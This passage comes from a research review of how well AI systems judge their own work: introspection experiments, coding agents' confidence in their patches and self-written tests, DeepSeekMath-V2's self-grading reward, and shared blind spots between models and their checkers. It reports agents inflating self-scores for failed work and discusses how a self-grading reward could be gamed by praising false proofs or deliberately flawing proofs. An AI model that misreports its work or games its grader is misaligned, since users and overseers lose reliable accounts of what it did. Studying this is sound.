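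They also tested whether these ratings help models decide when to abstain. On hard tasks, Claude was right 28.2 per cent of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain after considering its confidence, it was right on 35.2 per cent of the questions it answered, and when it considered effort instead, it was right on 39.4 per cent. For GPT the choice made almost no difference (45.6 and 45.7 per cent). Gemini's ratings before each task helped predict its failures, but it abstained on very few of the tasks it would have got wrong, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4 to 53.0 per cent. A developer could make better use of such a model's ratings by having a separate program use them to decide when to withhold an answer.

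### Whether the model has special access to itself

A model can give useful confidence ratings without detecting anything about its internal state. It may have learned that questions about obscure birthdays are hard, which an outside observer could learn too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings draw on anything more than this. They report that larger models gave lower effort ratings for the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. The case for building the test into a model is stronger if the model has information about itself that outsiders lack.

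Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using two models with the same design but different training text. They trained each model to predict which questions it would answer correctly. On questions that only model A got right, the average predicted chance of being right, P(IK), was 46 per cent for A and 41 per cent for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 41 per cent for A and 48 per cent for B. The predictions were therefore partly specific to each model, but this doesn't require special access. Each model had learned from a record of its own successes, and an outsider with the same record could have noticed the same patterns.

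A second experiment gave both models the same record, so an advantage for a model in predicting its own successes would show that its network contains useful information that the record lacks. The version that started from B reached an AUROC of 0.872 when predicting B's successes, compared with 0.846 for the version that started from A. The two versions were equal at 0.863 when predicting A's successes, so the experiment's only evidence of such an advantage is the small difference for B.

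Binder and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. This is good evidence that the first model used information beyond those examples, but it doesn't show what information. The model may have worked out its likely answer and then described it, which wouldn't help it judge whether that answer was right.

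*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities that the same models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. This is a stricter test than using a less similar model, where differences between the two models alone could make the answers look like introspection. The study tested only knowledge of language, and models might still have access to other internal states.

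Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, changed models' internal states directly, using a method called concept injection. The experimenter finds a pattern of activations associated with a concept, adds it to the network while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Since the prompt contains no trace of the concept, a correct report has to depend on the activations. The most capable models sometimes detected and named the concept, but failed in most trials.

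A model that names the injected concept proves little by itself, because the injection makes related words more likely. A strong injection might also disturb the network so much that it answers yes to any question, so experimenters need to include unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Even a convincing success would only show that the network can detect an artificial disturbance, whereas confidence depends on whether it holds a particular fact. A more relevant test would remove one fact from the network and check whether P(IK) falls for questions about that fact but stays the same for questions about equally obscure facts.

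## Coding agents that judge their own work

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands until it considers a task finished. It can read the code it is working on and usually run it, whereas a model that answers a trivia question has little to check its answer against. One might therefore expect coding agents to judge their work better than chatbots judge their answers. If they do, people who delegate programming could accept the patches (sets of changes to a program) that the agent is sure about and review only the rest.

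### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well coding agents judge their own work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a patch succeeded if it passed the benchmark's tests. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. Because the same model attempted the tasks and made the estimates, differences between its estimates should come from what it had seen or how the question was framed.

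The assessing agent could read files, search the code and look through its history, but it couldn't run anything. It had only the task description and the existing code before the work, and also had the patch afterward. The third row for each model in the table comes from a prompt with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model and actual success rate | Estimate | Average prediction | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
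|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug-finding review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, bug-finding review | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
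| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug-finding review | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All the average predictions were far too high. Always predicting 50 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any score in the table. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the predictions for failed tasks were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of the predictions for successful tasks were below 30 per cent.

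Agents tended to rank tasks by their chance of success more accurately before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the agent's attention away from how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45 per cent chance of success, because the patch would need the exact name that the underlying Chromium software uses for the setting. After reading a tidy-looking patch, it gave 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

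This explanation is reasonable, but the difference it explains may not be real. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 afterwards (0.42 to 0.67). None of the differences was statistically significant. The early estimate had the higher AUROC for all three models, but chance alone would produce that one time in eight.

An agent might also overrate its work because it prefers its own style. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT's ratings averaged 74 per cent for its own patches and 51 per cent for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72 per cent for its own and 91 per cent for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT did succeed more often on the full set of tasks, so a preference for their own work can't explain why both were overconfident. A vote among models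 wouldn't have helped much, because before the work all three made the same prediction about whether the attempt would succeed on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Estimates during the work

If an agent's confidence dropped when an attempt was going wrong, a user could stop it early and save the cost of finishing. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates when an attempt was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Average confidence fell from 67 to 47 per cent for GPT, from 87 to 67 for Gemini, and from 58 to 17 for Claude, which ended below its actual success rate. But confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones (46 points against 38). Stopping the attempts with the largest drops would have thrown away many good patches.

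Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in Claude's Sonnet models. They had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. It is unclear why the two studies differ, since they used different Claude models, prompts and tasks, and models succeed more often on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro. Neither study found that seeing more of the work reliably helps an agent tell success from failure. In Barkan's study, only four of the ten models ranked their attempts significantly better at the end than after the first step.

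Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models become more careful when mistakes cost money. They offered each model nine small programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the contracts so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each prompt included the results of earlier contracts.

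GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although its confidence estimates got no better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Rejecting contracts at random would have left its average profit at zero, so it must have tended to reject the ones it would have failed. It seems to have learned to act on information it already had. Even after seeing their failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given these estimates, so the poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

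### Asking the agent to find bugs

In an ordinary review, the agent judges whether a patch is correct, which may encourage it to look for reasons to approve it. The bug-finding prompt instead instructs the agent to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps. The agent explores the surrounding code, looks for flaws, reports them, and only then estimates the probability of success. This costs an average of $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23.

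One failed patch is an example of what can be found through the extra work. The patch was meant to make the search function of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an additional identifier for each book. During a search, the program requests a list of fields from a search engine, and a function called get_doc then builds the response from the fields that come back. The patch only added the new identifier to the list of requested fields and left get_doc unchanged.

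The ordinary reviewer found that the new line matched the existing lines for similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data into get_doc and found that the function didn't include the new field, so the program would drop the identifier before the user saw it, even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25 per cent chance.

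The prompt doesn't always work so well. In another case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty patch 92 per cent, and the bug-finding reviewer dismissed its own concerns as minor and still gave the patch 85 per cent.

Across all 100 tasks, the bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration for every model. It might have done this by making an overconfident agent more pessimistic about every patch, or by lowering confidence mainly in the bad patches, which would mean the agent had found relevant information. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

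| Model | Fall in confidence, successful patches | Fall in confidence, failed patches | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt only made the reviews more pessimistic. A developer could get the same benefit more easily with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate observed at that confidence. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But a low ECE does not show that the reviews distinguish working patches from faulty ones, because giving every patch a 35 per cent chance of success would produce an ECE of zero. Platt scaling also needs a set of past patches whose results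 are known.

The prompt seems to have added information for Gemini and Claude, since their confidence fell two to four times as much for failed patches as for successful ones. But these differences weren't statistically significant either (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Another approach was to take the lower of the estimates from before and after the work. This improved calibration for GPT and Claude but left their AUROC almost the same as for an ordinary review, so the improvement again looks like the result of general pessimism.

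### Self-scores from newer models

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) is a benchmark that mainly tests whether agents can control how long they work, but its appendix describes preliminary experiments in which more recent models scored their own work on ProgramBench. Each agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The official score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes.

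Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65 per cent of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61 per cent, but both overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points. Their self-scores had little correlation with their real scores, and they gave themselves high marks even for work that failed.

In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored their own work in a separate turn after finishing. Sol consistently overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 per cent to two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

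This apparent change from overconfidence to modesty could also result from Opus 5 doing better work. Opus 5 scored 96.8 per cent on average in these experiments, so it had little room to overrate itself. A model that always gives itself about 85 per cent will look overconfident when it does badly and modest when it does well. A more informative test is whether the self-score falls when the work is bad. When the models tried to reproduce PHP, a large programming-language implementation, both self-scores fell, but only to about 70 per cent. The real scores were 7 and 14.5 per cent.

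These self-scores estimate the share of tests passed rather than the probability of success, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures. The prompts also changed between the two experiments, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't collect self-scores from GPT-6 Astra, which they used in their main tests. The results still suggest that better programming skills alone have not enabled agents to estimate reliably how badly they have failed.

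### Training an agent to predict its failure

All the agents so far were only prompted to assess themselves. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained small agents to do it, though on text-based games and simulated shopping rather than programming. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for this confidence was

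1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used for single answers, but here every step receives the final outcome as its label. An agent that states 90 per cent early in an attempt that later fails earns 0.19 for that step, and one that states 20 per cent earns 0.96. The training method makes several attempts at each task anyway, so the labels cost nothing extra. Separate rewards encouraged the agent to complete the task, write its confidence in the right format and, in most versions, avoid giving the same extreme value every time.

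Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 1,000 recorded steps from each of three environments. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), from 0.58 to 0.72 on text adventures (TextWorld), and from 0.46 to 0.85 on simulated shopping (WebShop). But successful and failed attempts differ in length, so the step number alone partly predicts the outcome. A simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, higher than the trained model's confidence in the first two environments. When Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

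In a second experiment, the model learned from its own attempts at the household tasks. Four versions of the reward reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this reduction probably came from the model learning that success was rare. The agent completed about 20 per cent of the tasks, but failed attempts contained many more steps, so fewer than 6 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent.

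Its ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10 per cent of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. The training didn't noticeably reduce the agent's success at the tasks.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara separately measured its ability to predict which tasks are too hard and its ability to predict which of several attempts at the same task will succeed. An ordinary AUROC combines the two. Only the first ability seems to have improved. For attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, it was slightly lower after training, though few tasks had both successful and failed attempts.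 No version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for this second ability.

The training method helps explain this. If all attempts at a hard task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of every attempt, including the first. The agent can learn that the task is hard, but it has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

An agent that can only tell hard tasks from easy ones could help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but not which finished patch to accept. Kaddour and colleagues compared patches for different tasks, so an agent in their study could reach a fairly good AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong with a patch. Estimates made before the work, which can draw only on the task's difficulty and the model's general ability, did at least as well as an ordinary review of the patch.

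There is little evidence yet that the training transfers. Hathidara trained a separate model for each environment and did not report testing any of them in a different one. Repeating the live training in TextWorld improved predictions of the outcome of individual attempts during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. A control model that received no reward for accurate confidence did about as well in those early steps, so the cause of the gain is uncertain. In WebShop, the live agent succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, too rarely to measure how well it predicted the outcome of individual attempts. A 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the household tasks, from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. These experiments do not establish whether the same training would work for large models on programming tasks.

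### Tests that agents write themselves

Coding agents can also write and run tests. The results depend on what the program does as well as on the agent's judgment of it, so a test can reveal a crash, an unexpected value or a change that broke another function.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks to see how agents use the tests they write. Writing more tests was not associated with solving more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 84 per cent of its attempts and solved 74 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 created them in only 2 per cent and solved 72 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 98 per cent and solved 63 per cent.

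Agents used many of these files more to explore the program than to test it. A print statement shows a value for the agent to interpret, whereas an assertion specifies the expected value and fails if the actual value differs. In attempts that solved the task, Claude's test files averaged 20 print statements and five assertions. Print statements outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to analyse.

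Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts to see whether the tests made a difference. GPT-5.2 wrote tests in nearly every attempt when asked to, but it solved 359 of the 500 tasks both with and without the request, gaining 27 tasks and losing 27 others. When told not to write new tests, Kimi solved 13 fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a real drop of as many as 6 percentage points for Kimi. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show that testing in general is useless.

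An agent's test can contain the same mistake as its code. Suppose a user asks for all library loans due "by 5 May", and the agent takes this to exclude 5 May. It writes code that leaves out the loan due that day and a test that expects four loans instead of the correct five, so the code passes. More than half of the assertions that Chen and colleagues analysed required an exact value like this, and the reliability of such a check depends on the agent's reason for expecting that value.

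The OpenLibrary patch shows a related problem. A test that checked whether the new identifier was in the list of requested fields would have passed, while one that ran a search and looked for the identifier in the response would have exposed the mistake. But an agent that thinks the list is the only thing to change has little reason to write the second test.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a larger example, in which agents recreated existing utilities from their manuals without running the originals. One kind was a build tool such as make, which compiles software from its source files. It passed all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The code and the tests came from the same specification, and the manuals sometimes contradicted themselves or differed from what the original program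 did. Building real software was a much stronger check. The study also recommends reviewing the tests separately, to distinguish those that check the program's behaviour from those that only check that it runs.

Agents working on ProgramBench can run the original program, so they can get correct expected values without relying on the manual. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still overrated their work by about 20 points. One likely reason is that an agent can compare its program with the original only on inputs it thinks to try, and the hidden tests include others.

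## A mathematics model trained to grade its own proofs

A coding agent can at least run its program, but someone has to read a mathematical proof written in ordinary language to find any step that doesn't follow. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a language model to check the proofs it writes in this way. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained a grader to apply a written marking scheme, then trained the proof writer to grade itself in the same way.

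Rewarding a model for correct final answers, as is usual, doesn't ensure that its reasoning is sound. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Many problems also have no final answer to check, because they ask for a proof of a stated result. Shao and colleagues say that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and then label them valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

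### The marking scheme and the two graders

The marking scheme has three grades. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and justifies every step, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap. Citing a result from a paper isn't enough unless the proof also proves that result. The same scheme applies to every problem and doesn't require a reference solution, so it could in principle work for problems that nobody has solved.

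To train the grader, which they call the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts graded a sample of them. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a grade s′. If the expert's grade is s, and the output has the right format, the verifier's reward is

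1 − |s′ − s|

This reward depends only on the grade. If the expert graded a proof 0, the verifier gets the full reward for also grading it 0, even if it invented every flaw it listed. A writer that relied on such a list would try to fix steps that were already correct.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check the first. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from these grades to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the verifier's grade. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise that score, the increase may overstate the improvement.

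The second check can catch flaws that an analysis invents but not flaws that it misses, because its instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the comparison with the expert's grade penalises missed flaws.

### Rewarding an honest grade

Before this training, the proof writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues made it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

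R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the writer's own grade, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The table gives the reward in several cases, assuming that R_meta is 1 except where the writer invents a flaw.

| Verifier's grade | Writer's assessment | Reward for the proof | Reward for the assessment | Total |
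|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, naming the real flaw | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, reporting no flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, naming the real flaw | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, reporting no flaw | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1, reporting no flaw | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, inventing a flaw | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

A writer with a badly flawed proof thus earns 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for overpraising the proof. It can earn much more by repairing the flaw before submitting the proof. But the fifth row also applies when the verifier misses an error, so the writer can receive the full reward for praising a false proof.

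Unlike the Brier-based rewards for stated confidence, this formula doesn't encourage the writer to report how sure it is. If the verifier is 60 per cent likely to give a proof 1 and otherwise gives it 0, the writer maximises its expected reward by grading the proof 1. The self-grade therefore predicts the most likely verdict but doesn't show how close the decision was.

The formula could also make it worthwhile to give up on very hard problems. Suppose the writer succeeds one time in ten and can't find the flaws in its failed attempts. It would earn 0.10 on average by claiming full marks every time, but 0.24 by writing a proof with a deliberate error and pointing it out. Shao and colleagues don't report that this happened.

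### Training the verifier and the writer in turn

In each round of training, Shao and colleagues improved the verifier first. They then started the writer as a copy of the verifier and trained it to write better proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the skills of both.

The verifier needs new examples in every round because the writer's mistakes become subtler as it improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, describes a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17 per cent once the model became stronger.

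At first, human experts graded the new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues later automated this work. For each proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw several times. A flaw is confirmed if most of these checks agree with the analysis. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are confirmed, the proof gets that grade. If no reported flaw is confirmed, it gets 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

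Repetition helps because a verifier may detect a flaw on one reading and miss it on another. If it detects a particular flaw 30 per cent of the time, it has a 94 per cent chance of detecting it at least once in eight independent readings. If it never detects the flaw, more readings make no difference, and the procedure records the flawed proof as correct.

In the last two rounds, the automated labels replaced the human ones entirely. The process as a whole still depends on people, who wrote the marking scheme and graded both the first proofs and the analyses that trained the meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues say that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no figures. The procedure also discards doubtful cases, which should make agreement easier to achieve. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) criticise the project in *QED-Nano* for requiring human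 judgments at several stages and for not releasing its training data or reward functions, which makes the project hard to reproduce.

### Results in competitions

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses from grading, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds, so it could write more than 8,000 proofs for a single problem. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

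| Competition | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part of a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 points |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score in the Putnam competition was 90. The results are impressive, but all three sets of problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, and contest problems are a common topic on the website that supplied its training data.

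The other comparisons are weaker evidence. On 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, the model's first attempts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. However, the judge was DeepSeek's own verifier, and the model had been trained to score well with it. Qu and colleagues ran an outside test on the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. DeepSeekMath-V2 averaged 57.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 58.7 per cent.

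To test the self-grades, Shao and colleagues gave the model 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 IMO. It made 32 separate starts on each problem and could revise each proof up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. Average quality rose substantially with the number of revisions allowed. The proofs the model graded highest were also much better than the average proof, so the self-grades contain useful information, although the verifier again did the scoring and the model had learned to predict that verifier's grades. The researchers also say that when the model failed to solve a competition problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. A user would most need to know how often the model gave full marks to a proof that human experts rejected, but the researchers don't report this.

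### Self-evaluation and extra computation

A model that revises its proof seven times also uses more computation than one that writes it once, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. For comparison, Qu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and tried several ways of using additional computation on IMO-ProofBench.

| Method | Average score | Computation, relative to one attempt |
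|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.0% | 1 |
| Summarise progress and continue | 44.0% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek's cycle of grading and revising | 54.0% | 17 |
| Summarise several attempts and combine them | 56.9% | 22 |

The last method did about as well as DeepSeek's cycle without a separate grading step, which suggests that much of the gain can be achieved without explicit grades. This doesn't show that self-evaluation is useless, because the method used more computation and the model can still detect errors while it combines attempts.

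More attempts alone seem to help much less. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 30 problems worth a total of 210 points. Doubling one version's first attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised its score from 135 to 139. Eight rounds of grading and revising with the same version raised the score to 180, though this took up to eight times the original 128 attempts. Adding 64 attempts by a differently trained version raised the score from 135 to 159, using about as much computation as doubling the first attempts.

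Training with a verifier can also improve a model that later works alone. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes training a model in a cycle of feedback and revision, with a reward for reaching the correct final result. The success rate of the model's first attempts rose by about 30 per cent in relative terms. It made those attempts without a verifier, so more computation at the time of use can't explain the gain.

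None of these experiments isolates the effect of DeepSeek's reward for honest self-grading. Moshkov and colleagues mostly copied DeepSeek's reward design but set the weights to 1 for the proof and 0 for the self-assessment. Their system still won a gold medal, with other copies of the model as graders. The self-assessment reward therefore isn't necessary for strong results, though it may help, since they don't directly compare training with and without it.

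### Successors and shared blind spots

DeepSeek soon used the same techniques in a general model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a version called Speciale also reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 IMO. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) then used Speciale to generate about 400,000 examples of proof checking and a similar number of proofs as training data for a model with only 30 billion parameters. That model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems. One of the researchers, a former IMO gold medallist, graded all but one of the solutions, and a language model graded the other.

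Moshkov's system faced a stricter test because it officially entered the 2026 IMO, with new problems and the competition's own graders. It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold. Two versions of Nemotron each graded every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were full marks. It accepted proofs for four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks.

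The system estimated its own total at about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs, and those grades also totaled about 32. The system and the three models all scored the proofs for the same two problems too high, which the researchers attribute to a blind spot the models share.

Moshkov and colleagues also compared rules for accepting a proof, using 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge. They counted a proof as correct if the three outside models gave it full marks.

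| Graders and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on examples, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strictest rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. This is acceptable here because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the model can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better. Accepting a wrong proof, however, ends the search. The same grader would be much less useful to a student who wanted to know whether a finished proof was right.

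The two trained versions worked well together because they missed different errors, but one of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks was worthless. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. The original model had also given it full marks eight times out of eight. Because the models made the same mistake every time, more checks by them would not have revealed the error. The real rate of wrong acceptances may also be higher than 1.1 per cent, since the outside models whose grades were treated as correct can miss the same errors.

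This is a particular risk when a model grades itself. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research-level mathematics, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it graded them in a separate session. The system's developers therefore switched to a more independent checking stage.

### Why proofs suit this method

A complete proof contains nearly everything a grader needs. The grader can check each step against the previous ones, and a single invalid step is enough to reject the proof. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding it, which is why the meta-verifier can help. Most of the answers and decisions in the earlier cases lack these properties. An aircraft label, for example, doesn't contain the evidence that it is right.

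For questions with a short answer, a simpler way to make a grader more independent is to have it commit to its own answer before using the one it is grading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this with small models on school mathematics problems. After self-training, one model accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, even when instructed to solve the problem again while checking, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first. This method doesn't carry over easily to proofs, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common.

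Mathematicians can avoid relying on an unreliable grader by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a conventional program checks every step. Other fields first have to express their questions formally. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes having a language model translate statutes and precedents into a formal language, so that a deterministic program can check legal arguments against them. The program checks arguments only against this translation. If a contract requires "reasonable notice" and the model translates this as 30 days, the program will approve an argument that depends on 30 days, even if a court would have decided differently.

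## What is lost when the tested system runs the test

Many built-in tests share sources of error with the system they test. The program that checks legal arguments, for example, inherits any error in the model's translation of the law. If an aircraft recogniser and its alarm for unfamiliar images both learned from desert photographs, neither has learned anything about snow. If a vision network and its monitor receive the same camera image, fog obscures it for both.

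An outside test can avoid failing on the same inputs as the system, but it doesn't always. If the developer's archive has no images of snow, testers who take all their images from it won't have any either. Wherever a test runs, it is less useful the more often it fails on the same inputs as the system.

### How shared difficulty produces shared failure

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer compares or votes on the results. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the versions tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never talk to each other. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for another. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs will therefore fail together more often than once in a million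 runs, the rate expected if their failures were independent.

Let θ_A(x) be the probability that part A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for part B. Averaged over all the inputs that the system will meet,

P(both fail) = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two parts tend to be more likely to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions produced by the same process, so the covariance equals the variance of θ, which can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller extended the result in 1989 to versions produced in different ways.

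Suppose part A is the aircraft recogniser and part B is a check on its labels, which fails if it would pass a wrong label. Both fail on 2 per cent of easy images, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and on 50 per cent of hard ones. Each then has an average failure rate of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8 per cent. If the failures were independent, both parts would fail on 0.068² = 0.46 per cent of images. The actual rate is

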